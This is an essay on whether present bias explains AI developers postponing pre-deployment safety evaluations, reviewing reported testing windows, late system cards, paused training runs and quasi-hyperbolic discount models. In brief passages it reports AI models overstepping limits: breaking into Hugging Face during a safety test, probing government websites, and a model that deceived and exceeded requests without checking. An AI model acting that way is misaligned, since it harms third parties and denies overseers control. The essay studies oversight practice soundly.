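# Present bias and the postponement of safety evaluations at AI developers

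## Safety evaluations before release, and the claim to be tested

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate burdens and rewards. Economists use it to explain why people put off unpleasant tasks that they mean to do. Some commentators have applied the idea to AI developers. They argue that developers intend to test each new model for dangers before releasing it, but then test late or in a hurry because the work is a burden now and the benefit comes later.

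A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), observed that such models differ from conventional tools because they serve many purposes. That breadth makes them hard to test, because they can cause harm in many more ways than a single-purpose tool such as a toaster. For example, a model that can write software may also be able to break into it, and even its developer can find out how well only by testing it.

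### What the tests involve and who runs them

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour or safeguards that the developer means to finish before release. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists the main worries: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour.

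In the simplest case, a tester gives the model tasks and records how far it gets. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes outside tests of GPT-5 that covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Biology experts worked with a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request however harmful. They tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Testers in biology and cybersecurity also tried the model with and without its safeguards, to separate what it can do from what the safeguards prevent. Sometimes outsiders review a method instead of running a test. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained a copy to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Outside reviewers spent several weeks reviewing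 the procedure, and OpenAI changed it in response.

How much testers can find depends on their access to the model and the time they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of its internal signals and train it further on their own data, and white-box access gives them access to the whole system. Testers with one to three weeks mostly rely on existing tools and catch the obvious problems. With more time, they can build tests to fit the model, repair the ones that fail and run them again. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations. In practice, the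 time testers get before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days.

The developer's own staff do much of the testing. Outside evaluators also take part, such as METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for autonomous abilities and for deception. Government institutes are the newest participants. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The institute points out that state evaluators can also bring in national security expertise that private testers lack. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according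 to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

Neither institute can require developers to give it access to a model. The British one has no legal power to do so, and for part of 2026 the Trump administration also asked American developers not to share new models with it before release. The administration withdrew that request by October, according to The Straits Times, in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American testing is voluntary too. In August the White House settled a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). In September the heads of the largest companies signed an accord promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech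 firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, also describe that accord as voluntary, though its text leaves room for later laws.

Private evaluators depend even more on developers' goodwill. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide whether to grant outside access, which rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors regardless of their results, but it requires them to sign confidentiality agreements and submit their findings for approval before publishing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described the consequence in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*: "you have to stay on their good side." This matters for postponement because the company that pays for a delay usually also chooses the dates. In the car industry, by contrast, a government agency runs crash tests itself and publishes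 the results.

### Where an evaluation falls in time

Most pre-deployment testing happens in the last weeks before a launch, when training is finished or nearly finished. Testers often receive a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that the developer may still be changing. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, gathered the published dates with an AI model's help and spot-checked some of them. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. Those four weeks appear to be the longest documented testing window for any recent model.

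Testing early and testing late both have drawbacks for a developer. Testers who start early may examine a version that differs from the one the public gets, a problem that Charnock and colleagues raise even for a window of 20 business days. If testing starts once the model is final, each day of it delays revenue from a finished product.

A model can also be dangerous before its release. METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, argued in January 2025 that thieves can steal an unreleased model, that employees can misuse it, and that it can pursue unintended goals while working inside the company. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), recorded one case in which outside testers finished only after the company had put the model into broad internal use. Later events supported METR's argument. In July 2026 OpenAI's models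 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. By October the AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), wrote that risks now emerge earlier, during development. An evaluation before release can therefore prevent only part of the harm a model might do, and METR calls such testing probably necessary but not sufficient. Release is still the most important date here, because a new model then starts to earn money from the public, and because developers have promised to test before it.

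### What an evaluation costs and yields, and when

Some of the time and money an evaluation takes is spent while the test is running. Staff have to prepare access, supervise outsiders and guard against leaks, and Charnock and colleagues note that the people with the right experience may have no time to spare. Spending on computing power is growing because harder tests need longer runs. Materials can also be expensive. One evaluation company told Axios that a properly difficult hacking test would require it to buy unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

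These sums are probably small compared with the cost of waiting. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $183 million a day. A day's delay costs the company less than that, because customers keep paying for existing models and some of the new model's sales are postponed rather than lost. But falling behind rivals can slow growth. Revenue grew 45% over those three months, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing and links to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. A developer that holds back a better model for a month has some reason to fear similarly disappointing growth.

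An evaluation may also find a dangerous ability. Many developers have published safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the commitments found in them. One is not to deploy a model that shows a dangerous ability until adequate protections are in place. Under such a policy, a test that was meant to take two weeks can lead to a delay of months, and the developer learns this shortly before the planned launch. A rule that forbids release until a given evaluation is finished is called a gate.

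A safety evaluation requires work now, but most of its benefits come later. If testers find that a model can help someone build a weapon, the developer can strengthen its safeguards and prevent an attack months or years after release. No one can later point to the attack that was prevented. The company also benefits by avoiding lawsuits and scandals. It gets some benefit at release, because developers publish evaluation results alongside a new model, and these can reassure customers and regulators.

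Much of the benefit of safety evaluations also goes to people other than the developer. METR points out that crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys deal with risks mainly to the buyer, whereas a powerful model can harm members of the public who never used it. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A company can lose no more than it owns, so other people would bear any damage beyond that amount.

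### The argument in five premises

Discounting means giving a cost or reward less weight the later it arrives. A developer that discounts each further week of waiting at the same rate keeps to its plans. A present-biased developer applies an additional discount to everything in the future, so it may schedule a test for next month and then prefer a later date when next month comes.

Applied to AI developers, the argument runs as follows.

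1. Developers repeatedly put off evaluations they had planned.
2. An evaluation costs now and pays later, and present bias makes an agent in that position put it off again and again.
3. A company can be such an agent.
4. This holds although most of the harm would fall on others.
5. No other explanation fits the record as well.

If all five are true, present bias is the best available explanation of why safety evaluations slip. Each of them could fail separately.

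The premise about the record covers only postponement, which means moving a planned evaluation to a later date. Shortening an evaluation, dropping it, or never planning it is different. Testers have told Axios that they now get days for testing, where they used to get weeks, but a developer that plans a five-day test and runs it on schedule has not postponed it, though it may have planned badly or cared little.

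The premise about companies takes present bias, an idea first developed for individuals, and applies it to organisations whose executives, safety teams and boards may want different things at the same time. A developer can neglect harm to others without discounting the future at all, if it would neglect that harm just as much were it due tomorrow. Postponement also has other possible explanations, including close competitors, too few staff or chips, schedules that were too optimistic from the start, and a preference for not knowing the results.

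The claim circulates mostly in informal commentary, and the five premises are a reconstruction of what must be true for it to hold. Wentink (2026), in *Hyperbolic Discounting*, is a typical example. Hyperbolic discounting is a close relative of present bias, and Wentink defines it as a tendency to strongly prefer immediate rewards over future benefits or consequences. Wentink's signs of it in AI companies include shorter testing timelines, fewer exercises in which testers attack the model, and controls put off until later, all under the motto "We'll improve it later." The description is recognisable, but the definition would fit any impatient company, including one that never changes its plans. Wentink also asks whether competitive pressure led companies to discount long-term risks, and calls that the core pattern of hyperbolic discounting. This treats two rival explanations as one, because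 a company in a close race may hurry without any bias if coming second would put it at a serious disadvantage.

Explaining late testing by present bias is circular if the late testing is the only evidence that the developer discounts the future too heavily. To explain the delay, present bias must also imply something that could turn out to be false. It implies that the developer really preferred to test on the planned date while that date was far off, and changed its mind as the date approached without having learned anything new. It also implies that the delays should continue where the other pressures are absent, for instance at a company with a comfortable lead, enough evaluators and a realistic schedule.

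## What AI developers have postponed, shortened or delayed

The first premise of the argument is that developers repeatedly put off evaluations they had planned. Commentators often support it with news of hurried, late or missing safety tests. Such news has been common since 2024, but it covers six different things:

- A developer moves an evaluation to a later date. For example, it plans to test a model in the first week of March and tests it in April instead.
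- A developer shortens an evaluation, so that testers get one week where they expected four.
- Testers work on an earlier version of the model than the one the public later gets.
- A developer publishes its safety report, which the industry calls a system card or model card, only after it has released the model.
- A developer misses a deadline that it set itself for publishing a safety policy.
- A developer never plans the evaluation at all.

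The argument depends on cases in which a developer postponed an evaluation. A short evaluation can result from a postponement that outsiders cannot see. If a company plans four weeks of testing before a fixed launch date and starts three weeks late, its testers get one week, just as they would if the company had planned a one-week test. Late reports are also ambiguous, since the company may have tested late or only been slow to write up the results. Testing an earlier version of a model, however, usually means that the developer started before the model was finished, when it could have waited.

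### Short testing periods

In the most widely cited case, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The testers were evaluating o3, which OpenAI released on April 16. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, thought the company should be getting more cautious at this stage, not less.

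OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient because automated tests now did part of the work. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time on existing tests, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for, which can take a while to find. *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) mentions that testers of GPT-4 discovered some of its worrying abilities only after two months.

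The contrast between six months for GPT-4 and a few days for o3 is less clear than it looks. GPT-4 is a single comparison, and OpenAI trained it before launching ChatGPT, when far fewer customers were waiting for the next model. METR also had three weeks to test o3. In a passage Swan quotes in *Safety Versus Profits*, METR still considered this short and warned that more thorough work would probably reveal further abilities or risks. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* of April 2025 that METR's work lasted 15 days. Fifteen working days make three weeks, so the two figures probably describe the same period.

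A year earlier OpenAI had completed its safety tests of GPT-4o in less than a week. It had also sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team began testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. A spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the team but denied that the company had cut corners. The launch date clearly limited the testing, but the report does not give the safety team's planned start date, so it is unclear whether testing started late or OpenAI had only ever allowed a week for it.

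The periods that testers, journalists and OpenAI have made public vary a good deal:

| Model | Release | Who tested | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI and outside testers | Six months | The Decoder |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's safety team | Under a week | Windows Central |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | Some staff and outside testers | Under a week in some cases | City AM |
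| o3 | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Swan |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Four weeks | miclchen |

METR's testing period grew during 2025 from one week to three and then to four, which is about the minimum in the European Union's code of practice. Testing time has therefore not fallen steadily since GPT-4 for at least one important evaluator, though it may have for others.

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks to test models. They also said that developers often gave them a single connection to the model, shared with other testers and capped in speed, so they reached the cap before they could run large tests. A week under those conditions allows less testing than a week of unlimited use, so the number of days alone understates the problem. The testers were unnamed and did not say which models were involved.

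None of these reports gives the length that the developer had planned for an evaluation. The testers who spoke to the Financial Times compared the few days they had with the several months they said they would normally get. This comparison with past practice shows that OpenAI came to allow less time, but OpenAI could have decided to do so a year in advance.

### Earlier versions, late reports and missing ones

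METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5 and o3, and OpenAI also gave GPT-5's outside testers early checkpoints. A former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that testing earlier checkpoints was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final product. In the o3 system card, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had also received the final launch candidates, but it described METR's work as covering earlier checkpoints.

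If the last stage of training adds a dangerous ability, a test on an earlier checkpoint will miss it. This is a serious objection to the quality of the test, but it does not show that the developer postponed testing. A developer that wanted to avoid testing for as long as possible would have had a good excuse to wait for the final version. The practice also seems to have improved. METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, along with a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning text.

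More than one company has published safety reports late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said that the March version was experimental, that the company had already carried out safety tests, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card that August. OpenAI published o3's system card on time, but on April 24, eight days after the release, it added evaluations of the model's chain of thought, the text of its reasoning. OpenAI may have run these evaluations before the release and written them up afterwards, or it may have finished them after the release. Even if it finished them after the release, nothing suggests that OpenAI had scheduled them for an earlier date.

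Outside evaluators can also be late. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations and dates the report on GPT-4o to August 2024, nearly three months after the model's launch. METR's report on Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in October 2024, four months after that model. From GPT-4.5 onwards, METR's reports on OpenAI's models carry the launch date.

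Developers have also released models without any safety report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was not "cutting edge". According to Swan, xAI had still not published a model card for Grok 3 months after its release. OpenAI's reason is at least a consistent rule, since a model weaker than those already on the market should add little new danger. It also suggests that OpenAI never planned a report and so did not postpone one. Either company may still have run safety tests without publishing the results.

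The same caution applies to gaps in METR's list. METR lists no evaluation in partnership with a developer between November 2025 and June 2026, although OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in that period. METR was busy with other risk assessments in February and March, and other organisations may have tested the models that METR did not. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. Even if the watchdog was right, a broken commitment is evidence of postponement only if the company meant to keep it and put off doing so.

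One missing test may have been postponed several times. OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous its models could become in the wrong hands by fine-tuning them, that is, training them further on specialised material such as biology data. The test requires custom datasets, computing power and outside experts. The Decoder, following the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had run it only on older and less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o but gave no such results for any newer model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, raised the same concern. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

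There are two possible explanations for the gap in OpenAI's published reports. Staff may have kept intending to fine-tune the next model and found each time that the launch was too close. That would be the pattern expected from present bias, with an expensive test put off from one model to the next. Or the company may have decided at some point that the test was not worth the money, and said nothing about it. OpenAI did run such a test on gpt-oss in August 2025, when the danger was unusually obvious because outsiders could retrain the model themselves. It had therefore not abandoned the method altogether, but this does not settle which explanation is right for the models in between.

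### Missed dates

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days later than scheduled. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve, required evaluations at regular intervals. Anthropic reported the delay when it announced a new version of the policy and reviewed how well it had followed the previous one. It said it had used the three days to improve the tests, and judged that the delay had posed minimal risk.

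Unlike the other cases, this one involves a scheduled date that the company missed. But it missed the date by only three days, and this happened once. The explanation is also plausible, since someone who finds a fault in a test shortly before the deadline has learned something new and may reasonably take a few more days to repair it. However, people who put things off also often say they needed time to do them better. Outsiders cannot tell which description fits without knowing when the staff began work.

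xAI missed a date by much more, though for a policy rather than an evaluation. In February 2025 it published a draft of its safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, drew attention to this, and xAI gave no public explanation at the time. It published a framework in August, about three months late. Writing a policy resembles testing a model in some ways: it takes effort now and the benefits come later. xAI had chosen the deadline itself, and no launch depended on it. For these reasons the episode fits present bias better than most of the cases about tests. A company that published the draft mainly to satisfy critics, and never cared much about finishing it, would have behaved in the same way.

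The largest known interruption of evaluations happened in August 2026, when OpenAI put some of its own on hold for safety reasons. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had raised the security requirements for the systems on which it trains and tests its models. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of jobs involving its next model, Astra, would stay on hold until it had moved them to more secure systems. Some evaluations of Astra already met the new requirements, but others had to wait. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

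OpenAI technically postponed these evaluations, because it had just learned that running such tests could itself cause harm, and it held back the model's release in the meantime. Any sensible company might do the same, even if it discounted the future very little. One therefore cannot treat a delay as evidence of bias without knowing the reason for it.

### Releases and training runs that developers held back

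In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed launches or training runs for safety several times. Developers would rarely do this if they always gave too much weight to the immediate downsides of waiting.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for succeeding. On August 7 the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, therefore required it to strengthen its safeguards before going further. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and slowed Astra's development, possibly the first time that a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model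 citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The largest training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

By September 1, Astra's release was late by what a spokesperson called "a certain number of weeks". *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the spokesperson attributed the delay to the general pause after Hugging Face and to extra time to make sure the launch was safe. The length of the delay is uncertain because OpenAI had never published a release date for Astra. OpenAI said the new security work had set back its research, and it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

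OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September. Later that month it paused training again, after discovering that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. It promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to need more pauses, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

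The clearest example came on September 28, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In the company's tests, the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as reported by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The decision meant giving up a model that OpenAI had expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

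OpenAI had its test results before the month of the planned launch began, so it cannot have left all the testing until the final days. It then acted on them, although it was otherwise releasing models very quickly. Besides GPT-6 Astra, it had launched two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. Still, the cancellation is weaker evidence about testing than it may seem, because a company deciding whether to release a model that has failed has already done the testing. It may be quite willing to act on bad results and still be slow to run the tests that reveal them. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure after two embarrassing incidents in three months. A dangerous release in October could have harmed the company almost at once, so it had reason to cancel even if it cared mainly about the near future.

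Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain in this way. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by January.

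Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models because it had found that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It had restricted its own employees' use of one new model while it continued testing. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on both decisions, but wrongly describes the six weeks as a delay to a release. The pause in releases had no announced end date. The pause is more relevant here than the restriction because Anthropic kept finished products off the market after checking a safeguard and finding it inadequate.

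Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, a claim he has an obvious interest in making. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A newly listed company's share price can move for many reasons, but the rise makes it hard to argue that investors punished Anthropic for waiting.

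Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining may have little effect on safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would set back the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research, if the company keeps to it. Lifland's group wants a much longer pause, and its estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, so the exact number of days deserves little confidence.

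Amodei and Lifland may both be right. A model released six weeks late can lose customers to a rival even if the delay barely changes when AI as a whole becomes dangerous. The cost to the company matters more here than the benefit to the world, because present bias concerns how companies behave when safety has an immediate cost. Anthropic accepted some immediate cost without a scandal forcing it to. That counts against the idea that developers always choose the quicker option, but a bias could still affect some decisions more than others, especially minor ones that chief executives do not announce publicly.

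Developers do not always make these decisions alone. In June 2026 OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It planned to release the model more widely in the following weeks. The delay is better evidence of the government's concerns than of how much OpenAI valued waiting.

### How often a planned evaluation slipped more than once

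None of the public cases clearly shows a developer postponing the same planned evaluation twice. Anthropic once finished a set of tests three days late. OpenAI delayed an unknown number of evaluations in August 2026 because it considered them unsafe to run. It also left out fine-tuning tests for several models. This is the best candidate for repeated postponement, but OpenAI could just as easily have decided to drop the tests. The remaining cases involve short tests, tests of earlier model versions, late or missing reports and, at xAI, a late policy.

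The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that postponement is rare. To identify a postponement, an outsider needs to know when a company first planned to test, when it did test and why the date changed. Companies publish release dates and sometimes the length of an outside evaluation, but they do not normally publish their internal schedules. If OpenAI had planned to start testing GPT-4o in April 2024 and then postponed the start three times, the public would still have seen a safety team with less than a week to test.

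Even employees may not know whether a developer has kept its safety promises. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, that details of safety procedures were so closely held that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had followed through or who was responsible. Outside evaluators know when they received a model, but usually not when the developer first planned to send it. Confidentiality agreements also limit what they can reveal, as with METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

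The cases that become public are a poor sample. People who are angry about a rushed test have more reason to call a journalist than people whose test went to plan, so leaks may make rushed testing look more common than it is. They probably also miss most ordinary postponements, because a week's delay to an internal test, which nobody outside the team would notice, is unlikely to reach a newspaper. Most of the public cases concern OpenAI, which has had many former employees willing to talk. Every evaluation that METR lists as a partnership with a developer concerns a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Much less is known about testing schedules at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

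The first premise is therefore unproven, but there is good evidence for a weaker version, that OpenAI has several times given testers less time than they thought necessary and that several developers have published safety documents late. Present bias could still explain some of the short tests if they were short because work on them started late. An internal OpenAI calendar that recorded each test's original date and every later change would show whether this happened.

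## Present bias and the quasi-hyperbolic model

A developer's internal calendar of test dates could help distinguish present bias from plain impatience, since only present bias makes a developer change its plans merely because a date has arrived. This difference comes from how the developer weighs the future, which economists describe with a discount function.

### Three discount functions

A discount function gives the weight that a person attaches today to a cost or benefit arriving x periods from now. A period can be a day, a week or a year.

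In exponential discounting, an outcome x periods away gets a weight of δˣ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Each further period of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. A person with a δ of 0.95 per week cares 5% less about next week than about this week, and also 5% less about the eleventh week from now than about the tenth.

Hyperbolic discounting gives an outcome delayed by x a weight of 1/(1 + kx), where k determines how fast the weight falls. The weight drops steeply at first and then more gently. Psychologists proposed this form in the 1960s and 1970s to describe how animals respond to delay, and later extended it to humans (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015, *Present Bias*). A more general version, (1 + αx)^(−γ/α), has a discount rate of γ/(1 + αx), which falls as the delay grows.

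Quasi-hyperbolic discounting keeps hyperbolic discounting's steep drop between now and the next period, but is exponential after that. A payoff now has a weight of 1 and a payoff x periods later has a weight of βδˣ, so the weights run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Phelps and Pollak devised these weights in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), the Harvard economist David Laibson applied them to a single person whose wishes conflict over time and named them quasi-hyperbolic. The function is exponential if β is 1, and the person is present-biased if β is below 1.

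The table gives the weights for one example of each function, with a week as the period.

| Function | Now | 1 week | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The quasi-hyperbolic discounter in the last row gives an outcome 21% less weight if it is a week away than if it is immediate, but each further week of delay reduces the weight very little. By the eleventh week, this person gives the future more weight than the exponential discounter does. Someone can therefore be present-biased and still care a good deal about what happens in a year.

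Economists chose the quasi-hyperbolic form over the hyperbolic one largely because it makes the mathematics easier. O'Donoghue and Rabin have since come to think that it is also more psychologically accurate, since most of the errors in exponential discounting involve the extra weight people give to the present. They concede that hardly anyone has compared the quasi-hyperbolic and hyperbolic forms directly.

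### Why a plan changes when its date arrives

Suppose that on Monday a person compares a cost on Tuesday with the same cost on Wednesday. The Tuesday cost has a weight of βδ and the Wednesday cost has a weight of βδ². The ratio between them is 1/δ because β cancels out. When the person compares them again on Tuesday, the Tuesday cost is immediate and has a weight of 1, while the Wednesday cost has a weight of βδ, so the ratio is 1/(βδ). With the numbers in the last row of the table and a period of one day, the Tuesday cost counts 1% more than the Wednesday cost when the person plans on Monday and 26% more when Tuesday arrives.

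Laibson put this in terms of the marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which someone would give up consumption on one day for consumption on another. If u′(c₁) and u′(c₂) are the values of a little more consumption on Tuesday and Wednesday, the rate is u′(c₁)/δu′(c₂) when judged on Monday and u′(c₁)/βδu′(c₂) when judged on Tuesday. The two expressions differ only by β, because the only change is that Tuesday has become the present.

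In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a person who must do either seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. They suppose that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked on February 1, but that on April 1 most people would be inclined to put the work off.

Suppose β is 0.8, δ is 1 so that nothing else discounts the future, and each hour of work has a weight of 1 before discounting. On February 1 both dates are in the future, so the seven hours on April 1 weigh 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 and the eight hours on April 15 weigh 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The person therefore plans to work on April 1. On April 1 the seven hours weigh the full 7, while the eight hours still weigh 6.4, so the person now prefers April 15.

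The person puts the work off if 8β is less than 7, that is, if β is below 0.875. Someone with a β of 0.9 would feel some temptation but still do the work on April 1, because the later eight hours would count as 7.2, which is more than seven. A mild present bias therefore changes only close decisions. If waiting doubled the work, a person would put it off only if β were below 0.5.

### Impatience, indifference and new information

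A person who is merely impatient has a low δ and a β of 1. Suppose δ is 0.85 per fortnight. April 15 is one fortnight after April 1, so the eight hours weigh 0.85 × 8 = 6.8 against 7, whether the person compares the dates in February or in April. The person prefers April 15 both times. Cheung (2024) describes the general rule that an exponential discounter may always choose the smaller, sooner reward or always the larger, later one, but does not switch between them merely because time passes. An impatient developer would schedule its tests late from the start and then keep to the schedule.

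Caring little about the outcome has a different effect from present bias. Suppose a test takes ten days of work and prevents damage equivalent to a hundred days of work. A developer that counts only a twentieth of that damage as its own concern values the benefit at five days, less than the test takes, so it would not want to run the test today, next week or next year. It may still announce a test to please critics or customers, then drop it later. To outsiders, this looks like a change of mind, which is one reason xAI's late safety framework was hard to interpret.

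People also change plans for good reasons. If the worker in the example learns on April 1 that a colleague can help in two weeks, and that the job will then take only six hours, waiting is sensible whatever the value of β. OpenAI put some evaluations on hold in August 2026 in response to new information of this kind. The model of present bias applies only to changes made without such reasons.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) offer a way to detect present bias without observing a change of plan. Suppose someone discounts exponentially and cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. The same 1% would apply to every later day, so a day one year away would have a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026, relative to today. Nobody cares roughly 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year. Even slight impatience over a few days is therefore a sign of present bias.

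A company that seems impatient may not be discounting anything. It may be hurrying to avoid losing sales during a week's delay, which is a real cost. Discount functions apply to utility, meaning how good or bad things are for someone at the time, rather than directly to payments. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this perhaps the most basic lesson of the subject. Even a strongly present-biased person who can borrow and save freely should choose the stream of payments worth most in total, then borrow or save to spend the money when they prefer.

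### Naive and sophisticated agents

A present-biased person's choices also depend on what that person expects to do later. Economists treat the person as a series of selves, one for each period. Each self controls only its own period's choices, and makes them based partly on what it believes later selves will do.

A sophisticated person correctly foresees how biased they will be later. A naive person expects to have no bias, and thinks that on April 1 the seven hours will look just as they do in February. A partly naive person expects some bias but underestimates it.

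In the example, the threshold is again 0.875, and people expect to keep to the plan if they think their β is above it. Suppose three people each have a β of 0.8. One is naive and expects a β of 1, one is partly naive and expects 0.9, and one is sophisticated and expects 0.8. The first two confidently but wrongly expect to work on April 1. Only the sophisticated person knows in February that the work will wait until April 15. Being partly aware of one's present bias may therefore be no more useful than being unaware of it.

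Both sophistication and naivete about one's own present bias seem to be common. People join Christmas savings clubs, which keep them from spending money early, and only someone who foresaw that temptation would want to join. But people also predict hundreds of times that they will start a diet tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that neither an exponential discounter nor a fully sophisticated person would keep making that mistake. Economists have found naivete much harder to measure than β, because they need to know what people predicted they would do as well as what those people did.

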